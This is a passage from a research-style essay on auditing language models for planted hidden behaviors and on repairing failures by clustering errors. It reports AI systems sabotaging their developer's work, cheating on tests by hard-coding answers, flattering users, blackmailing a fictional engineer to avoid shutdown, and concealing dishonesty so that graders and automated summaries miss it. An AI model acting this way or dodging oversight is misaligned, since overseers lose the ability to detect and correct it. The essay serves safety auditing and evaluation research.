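| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, not scaffolded | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

In the scaffolded tools, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts, runs them all and returns the results. The underlying techniques did not help on their own, partly because the agent used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When it could prefill answers, it often chose openings that the audited model would probably have written anyway.

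Tools that use internals had different problems. Honesty steering often made models admit to misconduct they did not engage in, so the agent pursued false leads. One model with planted misbehavior cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. SAE features for this model pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

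The ranking therefore reflects how much this agent could learn from each tool's output, which may be much less than the output contains. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and a stronger one might make better use of activations.

### How the training method changed the difficulty

Half of the AuditBench models were trained on documents describing their planted behavior, like Marks and colleagues' model, and the other half on conversations demonstrating it. All of them were then trained to hide it. The milder secrecy training used responses rewritten to reveal nothing about the behavior. The stronger method, KTO, also penalized the original responses that admitted to it.

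| How the model learned the behavior | Secrecy training | Average change when the agent also had an internals-based tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the milder secrecy training, but only 22.2% on conversation-trained models with the stronger training. On these hardest models, 9 of the 12 tools made the agent worse, and none improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

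Even for the best tool, scaffolded text completion, success depended heavily on how the models had learned their behavior. The tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two kinds of document-trained model. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on the conversation-trained models. Natural misbehavior seems more likely to come from examples and rewards than from documents that describe it, so the lower rate is probably a better guide to real audits.

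### Behavior that depends on the user

With chat alone, the agent found flattery reliably but identified deference to users' mistakes in only 17 of 64 runs. Adding transcripts from Petri, which holds long conversations based on written instructions, raised this to 41. But the agent relied too much on the transcripts and missed other things. It identified the withholding of information to protect animals in 37 runs, down from 60 without the transcripts.

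The model that praises only Anthropic researchers comes closest to sycophancy that depends on who is asking. The agent rarely identified this behavior by chatting with the model, and no internals-based tool helped. With the scaffolded tool that makes the model write user messages, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of varying the user's employer.

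Several of the internals-based tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, which may never have triggered the favoritism. The user messages probably reflected fine-tuning data with many such users. That clue might be absent in a model that developed the same favoritism naturally.

Internals helped more when the behavior had a clear topic. On one version of a model that is skeptical of AI regulation, chat alone succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. SAEs raised this to 8 and activation oracles to 14, while scaffolded prefilling and text completion each reached 15.

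### Evidence lost in summaries

Auditing agents can gather good evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion. When Anthropic had an agent play the auditing game from Marks et al. (2025), it found the hidden objective in 13% of single runs. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Repetition alone could explain much of that gain, since four independent runs would include at least one success about 43% of the time.

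Anthropic also built an agent that holds hundreds of conversations to look for unspecified problems. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged. Another agent wrote tests for behaviors that researchers had already named. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behavior from models without it.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) show in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* how combining transcripts can hide a failure. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to evade audits, and added two benign versions. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs then classified all five correctly within two hours, but the automated report and average scores exposed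 only one of the three saboteurs.

Summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but it was lost when the system combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other odd behavior. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Cluster averages can similarly hide a failure that is scattered across clusters.

The saboteurs sometimes wrote down their intentions, which made this test easier. But the benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made it harder. If the comparison had been with the released Sonnet 4.5, the averages alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs.

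### Deception probes outside their training data

Recent tests suggest that probes for dishonesty often fail on kinds of deception that their training data did not contain. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five types of truth also worked on the other types but did poorly on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on every kind of data in the study did about as well as the best individual probes. A single probe may therefore cover many kinds of deception, but only if developers already have examples of each.

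Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, are less optimistic about a single probe. Their best general probe raised the AUC by only 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception raised it by 0.108. They matched the probes after seeing the results, so the second figure is too favorable, but tests on synthetic data suggest that similar gains are possible when the type of deception is known in advance. The choice of instructions used to train the probes explained 70.6% of the variation in performance.

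*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on personas that contradict the facts and reports failures on role-play and reliance on spurious cues. The probes differ mainly in their training data. A probe trained on plain factual statements can perform poorly when those statements appear in a chat.

### How far planted failures resemble natural ones

Planted failures are probably easier to find than unplanned ones, for at least two reasons. Their training data is concentrated on one behavior, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that such narrow training may leave readable traces in a model's activations. Auditors also know that there is something to find, while a developer auditing a new model does not. *Distill to Detect* (2026) even tells two automated auditors, including the one from AuditBench, to look for a biased preference, though not what the preference is for.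 However, it gives no credit for a report that only says the model seems biased.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) varies the background information available to automated auditors of coding agents, such as a codebase or sample transcripts, and finds that it can affect how much misbehavior they elicit. The auditors start with a description of the behavior, so the test measures how well they can provoke a known failure, not whether they can discover an unknown one.

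Other features of planted models can make them harder to audit. Secrecy training may hide a behavior better than ordinary training would. The planting may also fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against a control, Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the control. Only seven passed, so if an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, the behavior may be too weak to find.

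Some of these methods have also found failures that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Korean or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of the model's activations and saw that it had wrongly inferred that the user's first language was not English. This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. Clustering the bad answers could easily have produced a separate group for each language and hidden their common cause.

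### The missing test of error clustering

None of these audits clustered the errors of the models with planted misbehavior, though Marks and colleagues did cluster training documents. There is therefore no direct comparison between plain error clustering and the other methods on a model with a known hidden failure.

The AuditBench models are public, so researchers could run this test. They could collect answers on many subjects, grade and cluster them, and let an agent make ten guesses about the planted behavior from the cluster descriptions. Given the geometry of embeddings, clustering would probably do best on behaviors with a clear topic, such as invented citations about AI safety, if the grader noticed them, and worse on deference to users. Comparing groups of models, as Hodoscope does, would be a useful addition.

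Until someone runs it, the entries on error clustering in the table rest on the theory and the less direct experiments described earlier.

| | Representation-based | Behavior-based | Internals-based |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Logs or training data, but not the model | Queries to the model. Prefilling and text completion need more control than an ordinary chat interface gives | Activations or weights, and often training data for interpreting features |
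| Prior hypothesis needed | None for clustering. Search needs a query | Often a broad idea of the problem. Matched prompts need a specific one | A labeled property for probes and a question for oracles. SAE features and activation descriptions need only a choice of prompts |
| Cost | Little computing. Someone must read perhaps 1,000 cluster names or a few dozen search results | 25,000 tokens written by the agent per AuditBench run. Broad audits produce thousands of transcripts | Probes are cheap. Training an oracle took 10 to 90 GPU-hours on open models, and a natural language autoencoder for a 27-billion-parameter model took about 580 |
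| Failures found | Errors with a shared topic, and training documents that state a hidden objective | Flattery, favoritism toward some users, and overt sabotage | The common cause of unrelated habits, secret words, and skepticism about AI regulation |
| Known misses | Search with an example of a habit usually fails. Clusters of documents can be too coarse, and clusters of errors tend to follow topic | Team 4 missed the hidden objective. Automated summaries missed two of three saboteurs | No tool found favoritism toward Anthropic researchers. Probes can miss unfamiliar kinds of lying, and activation descriptions can be false |

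## Repair experiments: what fixing the visible clusters does to the rest

Researchers can test whether error clusters are good targets for training by training copies of one model on equal amounts of data, chosen differently for each copy. They then compare the copies on questions that weren't used to choose the data.

### Choosing training data with CRAFT

Gupta and colleagues ran this comparison for CRAFT, their method of clustering descriptions of rubric criteria. They used four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and diagnosed each one separately in finance and law. For each model and domain, they made three training sets of about 1,000 examples:

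- CRAFT's set targeted the weak nodes in its tree of abilities.
- EvalTree's set targeted weak clusters of whole prompts. EvalTree is an earlier method that does not split answers into criteria.
- The random set started from prompts picked without any diagnosis.

The same teacher model wrote the answers for all three sets, and the training settings were identical. The researchers then tested the models on six finance and seven legal benchmarks. The diagnostic prompts require long answers, while the benchmarks require a choice, a label, a number or a short extract, so a model couldn't do well on the benchmarks just by copying the style of its training examples.

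| Model | Finance: random | Finance: EvalTree | Finance: CRAFT | Law: random | Law: EvalTree | Law: CRAFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |

CRAFT has the best average in seven of the eight comparisons. Its lead over random selection averages about 4 points in finance and 2 in law, but most of that comes from Qwen3-4B and Llama. The other leads are between 0.3 and 1.4 points and may be due to chance. Gupta and colleagues sampled each trained model's answers several times, which measures how much the answers vary but not how much training runs vary.

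The averages also hide losses on 14 of the 52 pairs of model and benchmark, where the CRAFT model scored lower than the model trained on random data. Most of these losses are small, but Qwen3-8B had two large ones. It scored 36.5 with CRAFT and 48.8 with random data on TAT-QA, which requires calculations from tables and text, and 12.7 and 21.8 on FinanceBench, which has questions about company filings. Its average was still higher with CRAFT because of its gains on classifying market sentiment, monetary policy and environmental topics.

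The results of repair depend on which clusters are targeted. When the researchers took all the weak nodes from one fixed level of CRAFT's tree instead of from any level, Llama's legal average fell from 50.3 to 43.6 or 40.1, depending on the level. Both are below the 46.9 it reached with random data in the main experiment, so badly chosen targets may be worse than no targeting.

All 13 benchmarks test ability. They give fair evidence that training on clustered failures can improve related skills in a new format, but no evidence about honesty or sycophancy.

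### A loop that repeats

Song, Razdan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Generalization Patterns*, built a patching loop, called PaDA-Agent, that can go around several times, unlike CRAFT:

1. The developer fine-tunes a small model and tests it on validation questions, which stay out of training.
2. A larger model explains the likely cause of each of 50 errors and the kind of situation in which it occurred.
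3. The system embeds these explanations and groups them by k-means into 2 to 10 clusters.
4. The larger model writes a strategy for each cluster and uses it to create variants of existing training examples. It also writes examples that correct individual mistakes on the training set.
5. Another model scores the new examples in batches and sends weak batches back.
6. The developer adds the accepted examples to the training set, fine-tunes again and returns to step 2.

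Song and colleagues tested the loop on Llama 3.2 1B. With 1,000 original training examples, it beat ordinary fine-tuning on all four benchmarks, by 32% on average. Nearly all of this came from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings to a passage, where accuracy rose from 24.2% to 51.2%. The ordinarily fine-tuned model did no better on it than guessing. The gains on the other three benchmarks were between 2.0 and 3.2 percentage points.

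The researchers removed clustering from the loop to see how much it contributed. HellaSwag accuracy fell by 3.8 points, and accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, fell by 0.3. Clustering evidently helped, but much of the improvement came from having more good examples.

The small sample limits which failures the loop can find. If 8% of a model's errors are dishonest, a sample of 50 errors will include about four such cases, which are unlikely to form their own cluster when the sample is divided into only two to ten. Song and colleagues also restricted their experiments to questions with checkable answers, so a dishonest answer with a correct conclusion could not count as an error.

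Repeated training on generated data can also damage skills that nobody targeted. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimated a Llama model's mastery of separate skills before and after training on accumulated synthetic mathematics problems. Skills that were already strong, such as handling money, improved, while some weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling, got weaker.

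KITE, the proposed remedy, finds weak skills without clustering text. A language model first tags each question with the skills it requires. A statistical model from educational testing then uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to infer which skills the tested model lacks. If a model fails questions about trains, wages and recipes that all require algebra, KITE can identify algebra as the common weakness. Like an outcome signature, this can connect errors on different subjects. But KITE can identify a weak skill only if a person or a model has put that skill on the list.

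### What repair does to an invented log

Suppose an assistant has had 100,000 conversations, and its grader recorded 1,000 errors. Of these, 920 form clear clusters, and the other 80 are dishonest answers scattered across topics, as in the earlier embedding calculation. The grader also missed 400 dishonest answers because they read like honest ones. The assistant has therefore failed 1,400 times, and 480 of those failures (34%) are dishonest answers.

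The developer writes training data for the clusters. Assume that this repair removes 90% of the clustered errors and changes nothing else, and that the retrained model then has a similar set of 100,000 conversations. Clustered errors fall from 920 to 92, which leaves 172 errors in the log, 83% fewer than before. The true number of failures falls by 59%, from 1,400 to 572, and 84% of the remaining failures are dishonest answers.

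The assistant still gives a dishonest answer in 0.48% of conversations, the same rate as before. Dishonest answers now make up a larger share of its failures only because other failures have become rarer. If a developer reports an 83% improvement in reliability, that figure mainly reflects the failures that were easiest to group.

The repair makes the 80 recorded cases easier to find by reading, but not the 400 cases outside the log. The recorded cases rose from 8% of the log to 47%. Ten errors picked at random would have included no dishonest ones about 43% of the time before the repair, and less than 1% of the time after it. One person could read all 172 remaining errors in a few days. These are good reasons to read them after each round instead of clustering them again.

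Real repairs rarely leave everything else untouched. If the repair also removes a share s of all dishonest answers, the numbers remaining are

recorded errors = 92 + 80(1 − s)

all failures = 92 + 480(1 − s)

When s is one half, 132 recorded errors and 332 total failures remain. The repair prevents 240 dishonest answers but removes only 40 more errors from the log than before. A developer who watched only the log would therefore see little of the drop in dishonest answers, which is the training's most valuable effect.

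If the developer finds the 80 dishonest answers and trains on cases like them, the model may instead learn to be honest only in cases that resemble the training examples. Suppose this removes 90% of the recorded dishonest answers and no other failures. The log falls to 100 errors, but 500 failures remain. Worse, the model may keep giving as many dishonest answers but word them so that the grader misses them. The log again falls to 100, while the true total stays at 572.

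| Effect of the repair | Recorded errors left | All failures left | Dishonest share of failures left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 1,000 | 1,400 | 34% |
| Removes 90% of clustered errors | 172 | 572 | 84% |
| Also halves dishonesty everywhere | 132 | 332 | 72% |
| Also removes 90% of recorded dishonesty, but no unrecorded dishonesty | 100 | 500 | 82% |
| Also hides 90% of recorded dishonesty from the grader | 100 | 572 | 84% |

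The smallest logs do not correspond to the fewest failures. Training on the logged cases also removes evidence of the remaining failures. Before training, one in six dishonest answers appeared in the log, which was enough to suggest a wider problem. In the fourth row of the table, only 8 of 408 appear, or one in 51.

Which row is closest to reality depends on how much training on some cases changes a model's behavior on others. Several groups have measured this, and their results differ considerably.

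### Training on cases like the test

Models in the Claude 4 family sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to fix this. Its main measure was the average rate of misconduct across three kinds of invented scenario, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

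The researchers first generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the assistant declined to misbehave. They also tried responses in which the assistant discussed its values and reasons. Finally, they tried a different kind of conversation, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice.

| Training data | Amount | Misconduct in the test scenarios |
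| --- | --- | --- |
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, misconduct declined | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two rows look equally good on these scenarios alone. But in a separate automated audit, training on similar scenarios did not reduce misconduct, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score of those compared. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training close to the test is risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much less common, which is the situation in the fourth row of the invented log.

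Released models fit the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models also differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

Training on data unlike the test was not enough by itself to reduce misconduct much. In the best version of the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should act and why. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. The quality of the reasoning in the examples seems to have mattered at least as much as how different they were from the test.

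Training on documents also helped, even though few of them resembled the test scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on texts about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. In one series of experiments, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. They suspect that the original failure came from a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, so a model put in charge of an email account acted like the AIs it had read about in fiction. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 behaved better in one scenario when the AI was named Claude than when it had another name.

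A developer who clustered the transcripts would probably have put blackmail, sabotage and framing into separate groups and written training data for each. Kutasov and colleagues made more progress by asking what the three had in common. But they used only a few known scenarios and mostly small and mid-sized Claude models, and their audit covered a limited list of problems.

### Fixes for ten known failures

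Training against a test can produce broader improvements if the test is varied enough. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 that designed repairs for ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, prompt injection and hallucination. The models under repair were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure for up to two days, proposing training methods, running them and comparing results.

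For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.60 to 0.70 has closed a quarter of the gap to 1.0. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean over the benchmarks, so a method got zero if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve. The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor rejected methods that trained on benchmark data or copied a stronger model.

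For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark never mentioned to the agents. The chosen methods worked on larger models too and, for almost every failure, in conversations run by Petri, the automated auditor. Petri was an independent test because nobody had used it to choose among the methods.

The repairs were often partial. The best method for sycophancy closed 26% of the gap on its benchmarks. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the deception score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, while the score for prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) fell from 8.7 to 2.1. The repairs also lowered scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check for lost ability missed these drops because it could reliably detect only larger ones.

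In an experiment especially relevant to patching loops, Chen and colleagues gave a team one benchmark for prompt injection instead of several. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team had not seen, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. They repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's refusals, giving each of three teams a different benchmark. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, but their winning methods made almost no difference on average to the other measures.

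Evaluating a patching loop only by the pass rates of its own clusters is like relying on a single benchmark. Adding tests from other sources would help more than adding clusters from the same log, because those clusters share a grader and a user population.

Each of these successes started from a named failure that already had several benchmarks. Chen and colleagues say their method cannot handle unknown and rare failures, because the agents would have nothing to optimize. The 400 unrecorded dishonest answers would count as unknown only if nobody thought to test for dishonesty. If someone did, a repair might fix many of them without anyone finding them individually.

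### Narrow data that changes conduct everywhere

Training a model on one subject sometimes changes its behavior on other subjects. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers trained models to give wrong answers in one area, such as car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car-maintenance answers suggested robbing a bank. Earlier researchers had named this effect emergent misalignment. It also appeared after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, but not after training on correct answers in the same areas.

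The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to look for a cause in GPT-4o's activations. One feature became much more active after training on wrong answers. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding the feature's direction to the original model's activations produced misconduct. Subtracting it from the retrained models' activations reduced misconduct, almost completely in some models and only partly in others. The bad answers about cars and money therefore seem to share an internal cause, though their texts have little in common.

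The misalignment was easy to reverse. After a model had learned to write insecure code, the researchers trained it on 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers to a set of open-ended questions fell to 0%. OpenAI adds that a small amount of unrelated good data can also work.

This is the most encouraging result for error clustering. If scattered failures come from one internal cause, training on any group of them might repair the rest, as in the third row of the invented log. But the researchers created the misconduct with a short round of narrow training, and it may be easier to undo than misconduct that develops over months of reinforcement learning. They also tested the repaired model only on a fixed set of questions, with no separate audit.

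The same mechanism is another reason to check repair data for wrong reference answers. OpenAI's harmful datasets consisted of wrong answers, while a repair set would usually contain only a few, so the risk is probably much lower. Still, the damage might appear in conversations far from the cluster, which the loop does not check.

### When stories about good conduct make little difference

A later paper, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), found much weaker generalization. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well, and a second copy on documents about AIs that choose to behave badly. A third copy received neither set. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

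On multiple-choice questions that closely resembled the stories, the model given documents about good conduct chose the better action most often, and the model given documents about bad conduct chose it least often, as expected. In chat tests of deception, rule-following and blackmail, these two models usually scored about the same, and both did as well as the third model or better. In tests where the models acted as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average.

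These results seem to conflict with *Teaching Claude Why*, where training on documents succeeded. The amount of data does not obviously explain the difference, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and one effective set of stories at Anthropic had only 14 million. Anthropic's documents, however, described a particular character and the reasons for its choices, and later training connected that character to the assistant. OpenAI used one existing set of fictional scenarios and followed it with training unrelated to conduct. OpenAI calls its experiments preliminary, and they cover one model.

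Developers at Anthropic are also cautious about their own results. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is an insider's judgment, not an experimental result, but it is seven months newer than *Teaching Claude Why* and concerns more capable models. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If so, a grader that relies on written reasoning will miss more failures, and the log will omit them.

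On this evidence, a developer can't assume that a repair will also fix other failures, or that it won't. Training helped most widely when it addressed a cause that the failures shared, or when the developers measured it in several independent ways, and tidy clusters don't guarantee either condition.

### Checks for a patching loop

A repair loop first needs a comparison model trained on the same amount of untargeted data, as in the CRAFT experiment. Without one, a developer can't tell whether the clusters helped or any extra training would have done as well. The developer also needs to test the skills that no cluster covered, since those may get worse without anyone noticing.

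A repair experiment should hold out whole behaviors, not just individual examples. If the developer trains the model to fix errors about tax deadlines and outdated code, they can measure sycophancy and false claims about completed work before and after. A change in those would show that the repair had affected behaviors it didn't target, for better or worse. The tests should come from several sources, because a repair can work on one benchmark and fail on another.

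Such tests lose their value if the developer uses them to choose among repairs. If 20 repairs have no effect on sycophancy and the measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the best of them will still appear to reduce it by about 3.7 points. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by choosing methods on one hidden benchmark and reporting Petri scores separately.

Matched prompts can catch some of what the grader accepts, but they take many runs. To measure a change in sycophancy, the developer must run both versions of each prompt on both the old and the new model. When endorsement rates are near one half and each of these four conditions has n independent runs, the standard error of the change is

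√(4 × 0.25 / n) = 1 / √n

Detecting a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 at two standard errors requires n = 1,600, or 6,400 runs in all. The questions should cover topics missing from the repair data. It also helps to vary how much the prompt looks like a training case or a test, for example by changing the AI's name or removing a remark about being evaluated. If the model behaves well only when those cues are present, the repair has taught it to recognize the case.

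Planted failures can show how much the grader misses. Suppose the developer of the invented assistant adds 120 dishonest answers on many topics to the conversations, and the grader flags 20. Its recall, the share of real cases it catches, is about one in six. Since the log contains 80 real dishonest answers, the estimated total is 80 ÷ (20/120) = 480, which matches the true total in this example. With only 120 planted cases, any total between about 330 and 720 would be plausible.

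The developer can then follow the 20 flagged cases through the rest of the loop and count how many end up in a cluster whose description mentions dishonesty. If none do, the loop could repair dishonesty only by accident, however good its grader is. The planted answers need a hidden label so that the developer can remove them before generating training data.

This estimate can be far too low after the developer has trained on dishonest cases. In the fourth row of the invented log, 8 recorded dishonest answers remain. Dividing by the old recall gives 48, but the true number is 408, because training removed the kind of case that the grader recognizes. Planted cases that are easier to spot than real ones also make the estimate too low. The developer should therefore plant failures before such a repair, and afterwards rely on tests that don't depend on the grader.

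An auditing agent can test whether a repair extends beyond the training cases, provided that its findings stay out of training. In practice, a developer who learns of a serious failure from an audit will want to repair it. The scenarios that revealed the failure, and close variations on them, then become training cases and can no longer show whether the repair works elsewhere. Before claiming that the failure is gone, the developer needs new scenarios, preferably written by people who have not seen the repair data. Kutasov and colleagues could tell that the effects of training on similar scenarios had not spread only because their audit differed from the scenarios they trained on.
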